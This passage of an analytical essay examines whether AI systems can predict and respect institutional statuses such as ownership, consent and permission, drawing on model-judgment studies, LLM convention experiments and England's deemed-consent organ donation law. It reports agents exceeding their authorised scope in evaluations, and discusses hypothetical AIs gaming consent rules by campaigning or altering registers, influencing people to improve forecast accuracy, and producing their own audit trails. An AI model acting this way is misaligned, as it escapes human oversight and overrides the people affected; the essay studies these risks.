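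Hart and Marmor seem to be right about predicting conduct. Marvin agreed to surgery because his surgeon lied about the insurance. An AI that modelled what the judges think consent is for could predict whether a court would find that he had consented, even if the AI did not care about patients' choices. But Dworkin's claim is about what the law requires, and judges can get that wrong. If he is right, an AI could predict every ruling on consent, but it would have to make a moral judgment of its own to tell which rulings were mistaken.

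## Do today's AI systems know these practices, and do they keep to them?

Today's language models can predict much of what people say about ownership, consent and contracts, and they often adjust their answers in the right direction when the facts change. But AI agents built on these models sometimes do things they don't have permission to do.

Predicting opinions about a status such as ownership or consent, applying the concept to new cases and respecting the status are separate abilities. A pollster may know that most residents of a town think a deceived patient has consented, but not know what those residents would say about a deceived tenant. A lawyer could work out from the rules whether the tenant has consented. A burglar may know who owns a house and still break into it.

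### Learning from what participants wrote

A language model is an unusual outside observer because it learns by predicting text written mostly by people who take part in the practices. The traveller saw only threads, and Searle's observers saw only players forming clusters. The model's training text includes contracts, complaints about broken promises, court rulings and arguments about who agreed to what. Much of it uses words like "must" and "should", which mark Hart's internal point of view. Some of it describes the practices explicitly, as a letter explaining the threads would have done for the traveller.

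But the text comes from many communities, so a model learns a mixture of practices. If someone asks it about a white thread without naming the village, it can't tell what the thread means any better than the traveller can. With consent, even naming the country may not be enough, because courts and ordinary people there often follow different rules.

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, doubt that prediction can capture what makes institutional language institutional. A model learns from a judge's ruling and from a forum post about sentencing in the same way, although "I sentence you to ten years" has legal force only when a judge says it in court. But a ruling may lead to an appeal or a prison record, while a forum post leads to more posts. A model that confused the two would be worse at predicting what follows each, so training somewhat favors distinguishing them.

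They also argue that such language is scarce. Parliamentary proceedings make up less than 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and its compilers excluded the US Congressional Record because of racist and xenophobic content. This scarcity may limit what a model learns about legislatures, but it matters less for promises and purchases, which people write about all the time.

### Who owns a sword made from someone else's iron?

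In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short stories in which two or more people have a claim to the same thing, such as a sword that one person forged from another's iron. They asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants, according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. Each configuration answered every story five times.

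The similarity of two answers is one minus the share of points that would have to move to turn one into the other. For example, turning a 70–30 split into a 51–49 split means moving 19 of the 100 points, so their similarity is 0.81. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

By this measure, a model's answers are about as close to a person's as another person's are. But an answer can score well even if nobody gives it. In one story, two partners share a tent that one of them bought. One group of people centred on 51 points for the buyer and another on all 100, while the models centred on 70.

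Suppose, for simplicity, that the two groups are the same size and everyone gives their group's central answer. Two people picked at random give the same answer half the time and differ by 49 points the other half, so their average similarity is 0.755. A model that always answers 70 differs from one group by 19 points and from the other by 30, so its average similarity to people is also 0.755. Any other answer between the two groups' answers would score the same. Matching the human figure therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a rule that any of these people follow.

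The models reached a single shared judgment in 28 of the 42 stories, compared with 18 for people. People split into distinct groups in 14 stories, and the models did so in five. In the story of the sword, the models agreed with the larger group of people, who gave the maker 70 points. No group of models matched the smaller group of people, who gave the maker 14.

The models also divided things more evenly within each answer than people did. On a scale where 0 means one claimant gets everything and 1 means an equal split, the models averaged 0.79 and people averaged 0.51. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of about 76–24 and 89–11.

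People disagree about whether the tent is shared or belongs to the buyer, much as they disagree about consent obtained by a lie. An assistant helping the partners divide their belongings would need to know about that disagreement, which an answer of 70 points doesn't show.

Changing the facts of a story tests whether a model can apply the concept. When the material was gold instead of grass, people reduced the maker's share by 43 points and the models by only 21. When other characters in the story recognised a later holder as the owner, the models gave that holder 16 points more, while people gave about four points less.

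That difference matters for cases like the forged deed, where the whole village recognises Ben as the cow's owner, but under the village's own rule it belongs to Ann. The models seem more inclined than people to side with the recognised owner. Xiao and colleagues caution that their stories differed in several ways at once, so recognition may not be the only cause.

### Whose idea of consent does a model have?

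In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated published experiments on human judgment with language models as the participants. Each session started with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answer to one version of a story to fit its answer to another. In the main runs, Arbel told the model to play a particular person with an age, a job and political views.

One experiment used another of Sommers's stories about deception. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the points. In the other, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much the lie mattered to the customer and whether the customer had consented.

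| | People | Eight models, average |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie about points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the lie about the item mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Consent after the lie about points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Consent after the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |

Seven of the eight models reproduced the surprising human finding that the lie about points undermined consent less, even though it mattered more to the customer.

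The models were much less accurate about how much consent people saw. After the lie about points, people's average rating was above the middle of the scale and the models' average was far below it. Someone using these models to predict whether people would say the customer had consented would probably get the wrong answer. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to judge that someone consented.

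Arbel argues that the models can't simply have been reciting legal doctrine, since doctrine predicts the opposite pattern. But the models may have learned the pattern from Sommers's 2020 article or from discussions of it. A new story with the same structure would better test whether they can apply the concept.

Arbel also tested the models on a hidden-fee case from Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's work on fine print. A company tells a consumer there is no fee, but the contract's fine print allows a charge of $2.99 on each payment. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the consumer's consent lower, and fairness lowest. Ordinary people and legally trained people had both given the same order, so we can't tell from it whose judgment the models had learned.

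Judged by the sizes of their ratings, five models were closer overall to ordinary people and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be due to chance. On consent, the models' average fell about midway between the two groups. When the models played an ordinary person, their ratings moved roughly 0.3 points closer to ordinary people's on each question. We would expect this if the models had learned a mixture of lay and legal practice, and the character they were playing gave them a clue about which to use.

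A third experiment tested how much judgments of negligence depend on whether other people take a precaution. On a 21-point scale, people rated someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more negligent when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. The models' ratings differed by 9.7 points. Together with the results on recognised owners, this suggests that models may give too much weight to what other people do or believe, although the two studies measured different things.

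*Prompting from the bench* (2025) is more sceptical of using models instead of people to judge ordinary meaning. It compares models with 1,346 people on 138 questions about whether something is "covered", with about 30 human judgments per question. If a model represents public opinion well, the probability it gives to "covered" should rise with the share of people who give that answer. The paper hypothesised that the correlation would be poor, and its subtitle states that large-scale pretraining is not sufficient for this kind of analysis. However, the small samples make the comparison noisy. If the public were evenly divided on a question, anywhere from 10 to 20 people in a sample of 30 could easily answer "covered".

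### Looking for the concept inside the model

We can't tell from a model's answers whether it stores a status as a separate variable. Ceresa and Ceresa looked for some related concepts directly in the internal activity of three open models, using a technique called a reading vector.

The researchers started with 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park. For each one, they told the model to pretend to be a "communal" person in one prompt and an "independent" person in another. The two prompts were otherwise identical, so differences in the model's internal activity came from that one word. The researchers used these differences to calculate the direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt.

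They then gave the model 35 new situations without telling it what sort of person to be and measured where its activity fell along that direction. A score of 0 corresponds to "independent" and 1 to "communal". They did the same with three other pairs of words and repeated an earlier experiment that measured honesty.

| What the direction measures | Llama-2-13b | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
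| Honesty | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |
| Civic role: communal or independent | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose: collaborative or independent | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility: obligated or independent | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship: accountable or independent | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |

Llama-2's default for civic role scored −0.047, slightly beyond the "independent" end of the scale. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers trained these models to be honest but neglected the structure of civic life.

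The result is about what the models do by default, not whether they have the concept. The reading vectors correctly separated all 20 held-out test pairs, so the models do represent the difference between the two words. A model can have a concept without using it by default, just as someone who knows what a trustee is may not think like one when a child falls over in a park.

The comparison with honesty is also weaker than it looks. Ceresa and Ceresa warn that scores measured against different reference words can't be compared directly, which is why they tested the four civic concepts against "independent". Honesty has a different opposite, dishonesty, which excludes it, while an independent person can also be a good neighbour. Changing the alternative to "communal" from "independent" to "individual" raised Llama-3's score from −0.039 to 0.376.

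The three models are small and old, and larger ones may differ. "Role" here means a general outlook, not an office such as judge or a status such as owner. Ceresa and Ceresa deliberately left institutions out of the situations, so the scores don't show how a model represents a debt or a deed.

One could use the same technique on ownership, looking for a direction that separates "Ann owns the cow" from "Ben owns the cow" in stories about deeds. If that direction also worked for stories about threads or milking, the model would have a single variable for the owner that didn't depend on any one kind of evidence. That would be much closer to finding a natural latent.

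### Conventions among language models

Language models can also develop practices of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. They randomly paired agents within populations of 24, all running the same model. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a population.

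All four models tested settled on a single name, three of them within about 15 population-wide rounds. In further tests with one model, populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The experimenters asked each agent which name "Player 1" should pick, as if the agent were watching the game from outside, and then used its answer as Player 1's move. Whether the agent was only predicting the practice or also taking part in it therefore depended on what the experimenters did with its answer. Any system that turns a model's predictions into actions likewise makes the model a participant.

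The names themselves influenced which one a population settled on. Ashery and colleagues ran a simpler game with only two names, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference for either, yet populations favoured M. Agents developed preferences once they had a history. In one model, an agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, with the same two failures, chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated until the whole population used M.

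Ashery and colleagues then started populations that already agreed on one name and added committed agents that always used the other.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
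| Llama-2-70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Populations of Llama-3.1 agents that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. With Llama-2, replacing M took a committed majority of two-thirds of the population. The human groups switched once about 25% of their members were committed, but no single threshold applies to all these models. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the Llama-3 populations were larger and their agents remembered only three rounds.

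These biases would help an outside observer guess which name a population used. The observer would have 1 bit of uncertainty if both names were equally likely, but has 0.93 bits for Claude 3.5 agents, 0.47 bits for Llama-2 agents, and close to zero for the two Llama-3 models. The customs of some AI populations might therefore be easier to guess than those of a human village.

Once a population has settled, one agent's recent history is enough to identify the name that all the others use, so the name is close to a natural latent over their histories. It is less clear whether the name is also a rule in Hart's sense, because agents could lose points but the game gave them no way to tell a partner that it should have chosen another name.

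### Can a model make a promise?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that patterns like these are norms only once people treat them as norms. He applies the same reasoning to everything a language model writes. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can then challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from it.

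Fenoglio argues that in a conversation between a person and a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, and only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on the output. Fenoglio also argues that the output has no standing in any practice until a person takes it up, even if only to reject it.

Suppose a company's chatbot writes "I promise to refund you". On Fenoglio's view, the chatbot has not taken on an obligation, and any responsibility for those words lies with the people who deployed it. If no memory of the session is kept and the company keeps no log, only the customer has a record of what the chatbot wrote, as only Ann did when Ben forgot about the calf.

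Fenoglio says that a more capable model would not change this, because it would still lack a position in the practice. In the same way, a law student might write a better judgment than the judge but still couldn't sentence anybody. The argument is about whether models can be parties to a practice. It doesn't show that they lack the concepts, since the student understands what a sentence is without having the power to impose one.

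Positions in a practice are also institutional facts, and communities can create new positions. People already hold corporations to their contracts, although a corporation has no mind of its own. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a similar standing. He argues only that a model can't acquire it just by becoming more capable.

### Staying within permission

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that frontier AI agents had sometimes exceeded their authorised scope. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, models pursuing a narrow goal in an evaluation went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". He holds that people were still accountable because they had chosen the goal and set the permissions, even though the models acted faster than anyone could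 supervise them.

A breach of this kind doesn't show that an agent lacks the concept of permission. The agent might have misunderstood how far its permission went, like a guest who thinks "help yourself" includes the wine cellar. Or it might have represented the limit correctly but given more weight to completing the task. Staying within a limit doesn't show that an agent has the concept either, since a fence can keep a cow in Ann's field without the cow knowing whose field it is.

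One could tell these explanations apart by describing the agent's action to the same model in a new session and asking whether the action was within the permission given. If the model reliably answered no, it could apply the concept, and the failure would lie in how the agent chose its actions. If it answered yes, the agent may not have understood its permission. Xiao and colleagues say it remains untested whether models' stated judgments about ownership guide their actions in realistic settings.

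Respecting a status also requires more consistency than predicting one. A forecaster who is right about ownership 99 times in 100 is very good, but a person who steals at one opportunity in 100 is still a thief. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding its permission on each task, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one breach in 1,000 tasks.

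## What should a value refer to when the practice can change?

An agent that respects people's permission has to know what counts as permission, and a community can change that. The agent should usually go by the practice in force at the time, unless it engineered that practice itself. England's organ donation law shows how this rule and the alternatives can go wrong.

### The same silence, before and after May 2020

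Suppose Grace, an adult living in England, never registers a decision about donating her organs or mentions the subject to anyone. If she had died in 2019, her silence would not have counted as consent. According to the explanatory notes to the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, the principle until then was that people had to consent expressly, and nobody could infer consent from the lack of an objection. Her family could still have agreed to donation after her death, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Busting the myths around opt out organ donation* explains, but the consent would have been theirs, not hers.

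The new rule took effect on 20 May 2020. If an adult dies without having made a decision or appointed someone to make it, the law deems her to have consented to donation for transplants. The *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* makes exceptions for people who had lived in England for less than 12 months and for those who had long lacked the capacity to understand the rule. The rule also does not apply if a relative or close friend provides information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the person who died would not have consented.

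Grace had done nothing by 2019, and if she dies in 2026, she will still have done nothing. In the earlier notation, S = f(K, G), the event G is the same, but the practice K has changed, so the status S has changed. Suppose a hospital's AI learned what consent means from text written before 2020, and a nurse asks it whether Grace consented. What should it say?

The practice also varies by place. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* dates Wales's move to an opt-out system to December 2015, so in 2019 Grace's silence would have counted as consent in Cardiff but not in Bristol. The Isle of Man still has an opt-in system. Scotland changed its law in March 2021 but calls the result "deemed authorisation", so an AI that tied its value to the word "consent" might treat similar silences differently on either side of the border. Ireland followed on 17 June 2025, so a model whose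 training text ended that spring would now be wrong about the law in Dublin.

### When a goal no longer fits the model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a related problem. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model of the world defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may have no clear meaning until someone translates it into the terms of the new model.

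De Blanc proposes deriving the translation from the structure of the two models. Let U give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities over several. The agent can then value a new state s as U(φ(s)). The translation should let each model simulate the other, so that they agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

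De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thought the corridor had four positions, then learned that it had five. The program matched the new ends to the old ends and spread the three new middle positions over the old two, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

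The agent was mistaken about the corridor, which had five positions all along. But an AI that believed in 2019 that silence was not consent in England was right. De Blanc expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality, whereas here the reality has changed too. The AI may not need a new model, because if it already has a variable for the practice, it only has to update that variable. Its goal is still unclear, though, because "respect consent" doesn't specify whose practice it refers to, or at what time.

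Matching the two periods by their structure doesn't settle the question either. If we match people by what they did, Grace in 2026 corresponds to someone who was silent in 2019 and so had not consented. If we match them by what the law allows doctors to do next, she corresponds to someone who had said yes in 2019.

### Four things "consent" could refer to

| What the AI's value refers to | Does Grace's silence count in 2026? |
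|---|---|
| The practice as it was when the AI learned it | No, if it learned English practice before May 2020 |
| The practice as it now stands | In law, yes, unless an exception applies |
| The function that consent serves | It depends on what the function is |
| The practice as people would endorse it on reflection | Nobody knows for certain |

The learned practice is the most secure of these. If an AI keeps to it, nobody can talk the AI out of respecting consent by redefining the word, and the AI gains nothing by changing the rules itself. However, when the rules change, people live under the new ones while the AI ignores them. The AI could be too strict in Grace's case, since she may have stayed silent because she knew that the law would make her a donor and was happy with that. It could also be too permissive. If England repealed the Act in 2030, an AI that had learned the concept in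 2025 would go on treating silence as consent.

Following the current practice avoids this and leaves the decision with the community, whose members plan their lives around the rules in force. "Current" has to mean at the time of the act. Otherwise the 2020 change would have turned an unlawful removal of organs in 2019 into one with the donor's consent.

The current practice is harder to identify, because hospitals don't follow the statute alone. Under the Act, relatives are asked for information about what the dead person would have wanted, but NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) says that donation under deemed consent can go ahead only with the family's support. In the year to March 2026, families across the UK withheld that support in 602 of 1,092 deemed-consent cases. Another 167 families overruled a decision to donate that their relative had registered or told them about. The Conversation's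 *Opt-out laws designed to make organ donation easier* reports interviews in which many relatives still wanted the final decision, while staff feared being accused of taking organs without clear family consent.

In England, families agreed to donation in 87% of cases where the person had opted in, but in only 46% of cases of deemed consent (Ferguson, *Hidden flaws*). Someone who knows that a patient opted in has 0.56 bits of uncertainty about what the family will decide, compared with 0.995 bits for deemed consent, which is almost the same as for a coin toss. An AI that followed the statute and treated the two kinds of consent as the same would misunderstand the practice.

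The more serious objection to using current practice is that it offers no protection against whoever controls the practice. An AI that wanted more organs could campaign to remove the exceptions, then truthfully report that it had never acted without consent.

Appealing to function makes that harder, because it depends on what consent is for. It can also guide an AI in cases no rule anticipated. Suppose the purpose is to treat people as they would wish. The policy background to the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* says that around 80% of people support donation in principle and would be willing to donate. If that were true of people who register nothing, counting their silence as consent would go against the wishes of 20% of them, while counting it as refusal would go against the wishes of 80%. But taking organs from an unwilling person may be worse than failing to use those of a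 willing one. If taking them is more than four times as bad, refusal is still the better default. People who register nothing may also be less willing than average to donate.

But an AI could serve this function without asking anybody. If it could predict people's wishes with 99% accuracy, it would match them more reliably than either default, and forecasts would replace consent. Many people want to make the decision themselves, and a correct guess doesn't let them do that. If the function of consent is to give people control, Grace's silence counts only if she knew what it would lead to. The answer therefore depends on which function we choose, and people disagree about that.

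The remaining candidate is the practice that people would endorse if they thought carefully and knew the facts. It leaves room for a practice to improve, and it excludes changes that people would reject if they found out how those changes came about. But nobody can observe this practice. English opinion is favourable in principle but much less so at the bedside, and it isn't obvious which view is more reflective, because the relatives are in shock but are also facing the real decision.

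Reflection also depends on what has already influenced a person. In the discussion under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a reader describes moving to a new community, adopting its political opinions within a few years, and not knowing afterwards whether to endorse the change. Another suggests that people can recognise "legal" changes in their values, such as developing sexual desire at puberty, and "illegal" ones, such as developing a heroin addiction. Most people would probably agree about those two cases, but they are more likely to disagree about a change in the default for organ donation. An AI that was good at persuasion could also influence the reflection it was supposed to defer to.

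None of the four works alone. The current practice is the best guide to ordinary cases, and the others help detect unusual ones. They conflict in Grace's case, so the AI should give the nurse the details rather than just say that Grace consented: she recorded no decision, the law deems her to have consented unless an exception applies, and nobody has yet asked her family what they know.

### Renaming dogs and rewriting registers

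An AI that valued dogs couldn't produce more of them by relabelling wolves, because the animals would stay the same. Institutional facts are different because people's records, expectations and rules are part of what makes them true, and a capable agent might be able to change all of these.

Under a conclusive land register, altering the entry can change who owns the field. An agent whose value was "never take land from its owner" could get Ann's field registered to someone else, then take it from her with the new owner's permission. An agent could also change people's expectations. A note stops working as money if enough people come to believe that others will refuse it, as happened to the Somali shilling in 2026, so an agent could bring this about by spreading that belief, without touching the notes. Changes to defaults may be the easiest to overlook, since changing whether silence counts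 as consent can alter the status of millions of people who have done nothing.

In other cases the status stays the same but the record no longer shows it. Ferguson reports that 39% of eligible people in England have opted in, 4.3% have opted out, and 56.7% have recorded no decision. If someone secretly deleted every refusal from the register, the people who had opted out would still have refused, but their records would look the same as those of people who had never decided. About 7% of people with no entry would be refusers, and a nurse who saw an empty record would have 0.37 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient had opted out, where before she had none. Only people whom the patient had told could correct the mistake.

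Records can lose a decision without anyone intending it. CBS News' *Changes in organ donor status can fall through cracks in the system* describes Raven Kinser, who had registered as an organ donor but later ticked a box on a Virginia driving licence form to say that she didn't want to donate. She died in a Virginia hospital six months later, and her parents say they found out that the box had made no difference. The United States has no nationally binding way to ensure that a refusal in one state overrides an earlier registration in another.

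### How to tell revision from falsification

England changed the practice, K. Someone who deletes refusals from the register leaves K unchanged but destroys evidence about what people did, G. Ben's father did the same when he burned Dora's deed. We can use this distinction to identify many falsifications, but it doesn't show that every change to K is legitimate. An agent could change a rule by deceiving the people who vote on it.

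A useful test is whether a change would survive if everyone it affected knew how it came about. England's change passes fairly well. Parliament debated it in public, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ donation law change due to come into effect in England* (2020) announced the rule two weeks in advance and explained that people could opt out. The Irish Times' *Average of almost 300 people per day add their names* (2026) reports that in Ireland nearly 40,000 people opted out within ten days of the law taking effect and 58,482 by the end of the year, so many people had noticed the change. A secret deletion would fail the test, because the hospital would restore the missing entries once it found out.

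Legitimate changes don't have to be wise. *Why did England change its law on deceased organ donation in 2019* finds that the parliamentary debates moved away from evidence about the likely effects, which was limited and conflicting, towards the view that deemed consent was the "correct thing to do".

Openness isn't enough either, because a government could announce a rule that people had no power to refuse or reverse. Publicity also doesn't reach everyone. Mays, in *England's organ donation law*, reports that many people don't fully understand presumed consent. The Act exempts someone who lacked the capacity to understand the rule, but not someone who never heard of it, although we can learn equally little from either person's silence about what they wanted.

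The wording of an institution's records affects how useful they remain after a legitimate change in the practice. If Grace's file contains only the word "consented", it mixes what happened with the rule that someone applied to it. An entry such as "no recorded decision; consent deemed under the 2019 Act" keeps the two separate, so a later reader who rejects deemed consent can still find out what Grace did.

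To guard against its own influence, an AI could also judge each of its plans by the practice that existed before the plan began, and accept a new practice only when other people caused the change. Campaigning to weaken the rules on consent would then gain it nothing, because it would still judge the resulting removals by the old rules. But the AI would be slow to accept reforms that a legislature had openly asked it to help draft. It would also have to know which changes it caused, and a system that talks to millions of people may influence a practice without planning to.

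### Predictions that change the practice

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect: classifying people changes them, and they in turn change the classification. Ferguson suggests that deemed consent may work like this. Once the law presumes that people are donors, some may stop thinking of donation as a gift and see it as theft by the state, while others may find it too ordinary to bother registering. Either reaction would change what silence is evidence of. The evidence for such an effect is weak. Consent rates in England fell from 67% in 2019 to 61% in 2023, but the law took effect during the Covid pandemic, and researchers find it difficult to separate the two causes.

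A prediction can have the same sort of effect. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, the term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it. "I promise" is a standard example.

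Perdomo and colleagues represent the effect with a function D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the expected error on D(θ_stable).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data it would produce. The two can differ, as a version of the paper's biased coin example shows.

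Suppose a hospital's AI forecasts whether families will support donation. Without forecasts, 70% of the families of registered donors would agree, and 30% of other families would. But nurses ask more confidently when they expect a yes, so a forecast above 50% raises the original rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, and a forecast below 50% lowers it in the same way. If the AI forecasts 70%, 74% agree. If the hospital retrains the AI on those results, it forecasts 74%, and 74.8% agree. Further retraining brings both figures to 75%, where the forecast matches the results and stops changing. The forecasts for the other families settle at 25% in the same way.

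| Forecast for registered donors | Families who agree | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is exaggerated but has the lower error because it makes families' behaviour more predictable. An AI rewarded only for accuracy could therefore earn more reward by influencing people, even if it had no preference about whether they donated.

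The stable forecast's influence is also hard to see, because the forecast is exactly right and the hospital might conclude that the AI is just a good observer. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however strongly the forecasts influence them, but that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose families would follow any confident forecast but divide evenly when the forecast is 50%. An AI that always forecast 50% would be perfectly calibrated but give the nurses no useful information, even though an AI that made confident forecasts could have predicted every case.

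The original results on retraining assumed, among other things, that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on people's behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches stability under weaker assumptions and argues that ordinary learning algorithms tend towards it by themselves. If so, a widely used model may come to agree with a practice partly because the practice has adapted to the model. We can't tell how much from the model's accuracy. We would have to compare hospitals where nurses see the forecasts with hospitals where they don't.

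Acting on a forecast can also keep people from getting the evidence that would correct it. If nurses stopped approaching families whom the AI expected to refuse, it would never learn which of them would have agreed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depends on decisions based on its earlier predictions.

Option pricing is a well-known case. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Traders used the formula to decide what to pay, and the model "made itself true" by shaping their behaviour. The paper objects to treating this performativity as a technical problem solved by an equilibrium, and calls instead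 for institutions to keep examining what their models do. That seems right for consent, since a rate of agreement could be stable even if nobody would endorse it.

### When AI agents pay, sign and keep the records

An AI agent that acts within a practice influences it more directly than a forecaster does. Suppose Ann's agent predicts that she would accept a contract and signs it for her. If she had authorised it to sign such contracts, she is now bound because of the agent's prediction. Her signature used to be evidence that she had decided something, but here it is evidence only of what the agent expected her to want. To preserve this difference, the record would have to show whether she approved this contract or only authorised the agent to sign contracts of this kind.

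If many shops and buyers used payment agents built on one model, an update to that model might change which money all of them accepted on the same day. Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about a quarter was enough to overturn a naming convention in their experiment. A currency backed by taxes and courts would be harder to replace, but a shared model could produce a minority of that size without anyone persuading its members.

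Record-keeping may matter most, because people use records to correct everything else. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that, by late 2024, language models had helped write about 14% of the wording in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. They warn of the "laundering of provenance", where readers lose track of where a statement came from and so become less careful about trusting it. This can happen even if nobody trains another model on the text, because people and institutions copy it.

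Suppose Ann sells Ben a cow by word of mouth, and Ann, Ben, Ben's bank and his insurer each keep a note of the price. If four clerks each wrote one note, with an independent 5% chance of getting the price wrong, all four notes would be wrong in only one sale in 160,000. If one AI with the same error rate listened to the conversation and wrote all four, they would all be wrong in one sale in 20. The AI's notes would always agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal an error, as with the village rumour.

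Using different models for different parties would help only if the models made different mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found that two models' judgments about ownership were more alike than two people's, so models may also share errors about who agreed to what.

Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, argues that regulators should rely on records of what AI agents do in finance, and on penalties, instead of trusting that the agents have absorbed the right values. The argument is mostly conceptual, and it works only if the agents can't write or edit the records that regulators use to check them. An audit trail that the same model produces only repeats its account of events. A bank's log of the payment, a recording of the conversation, or a neighbour who heard the price would each be separate evidence. Grace could likewise protect her decision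 by telling her sister, since a mistake in the register wouldn't change what her sister remembers.
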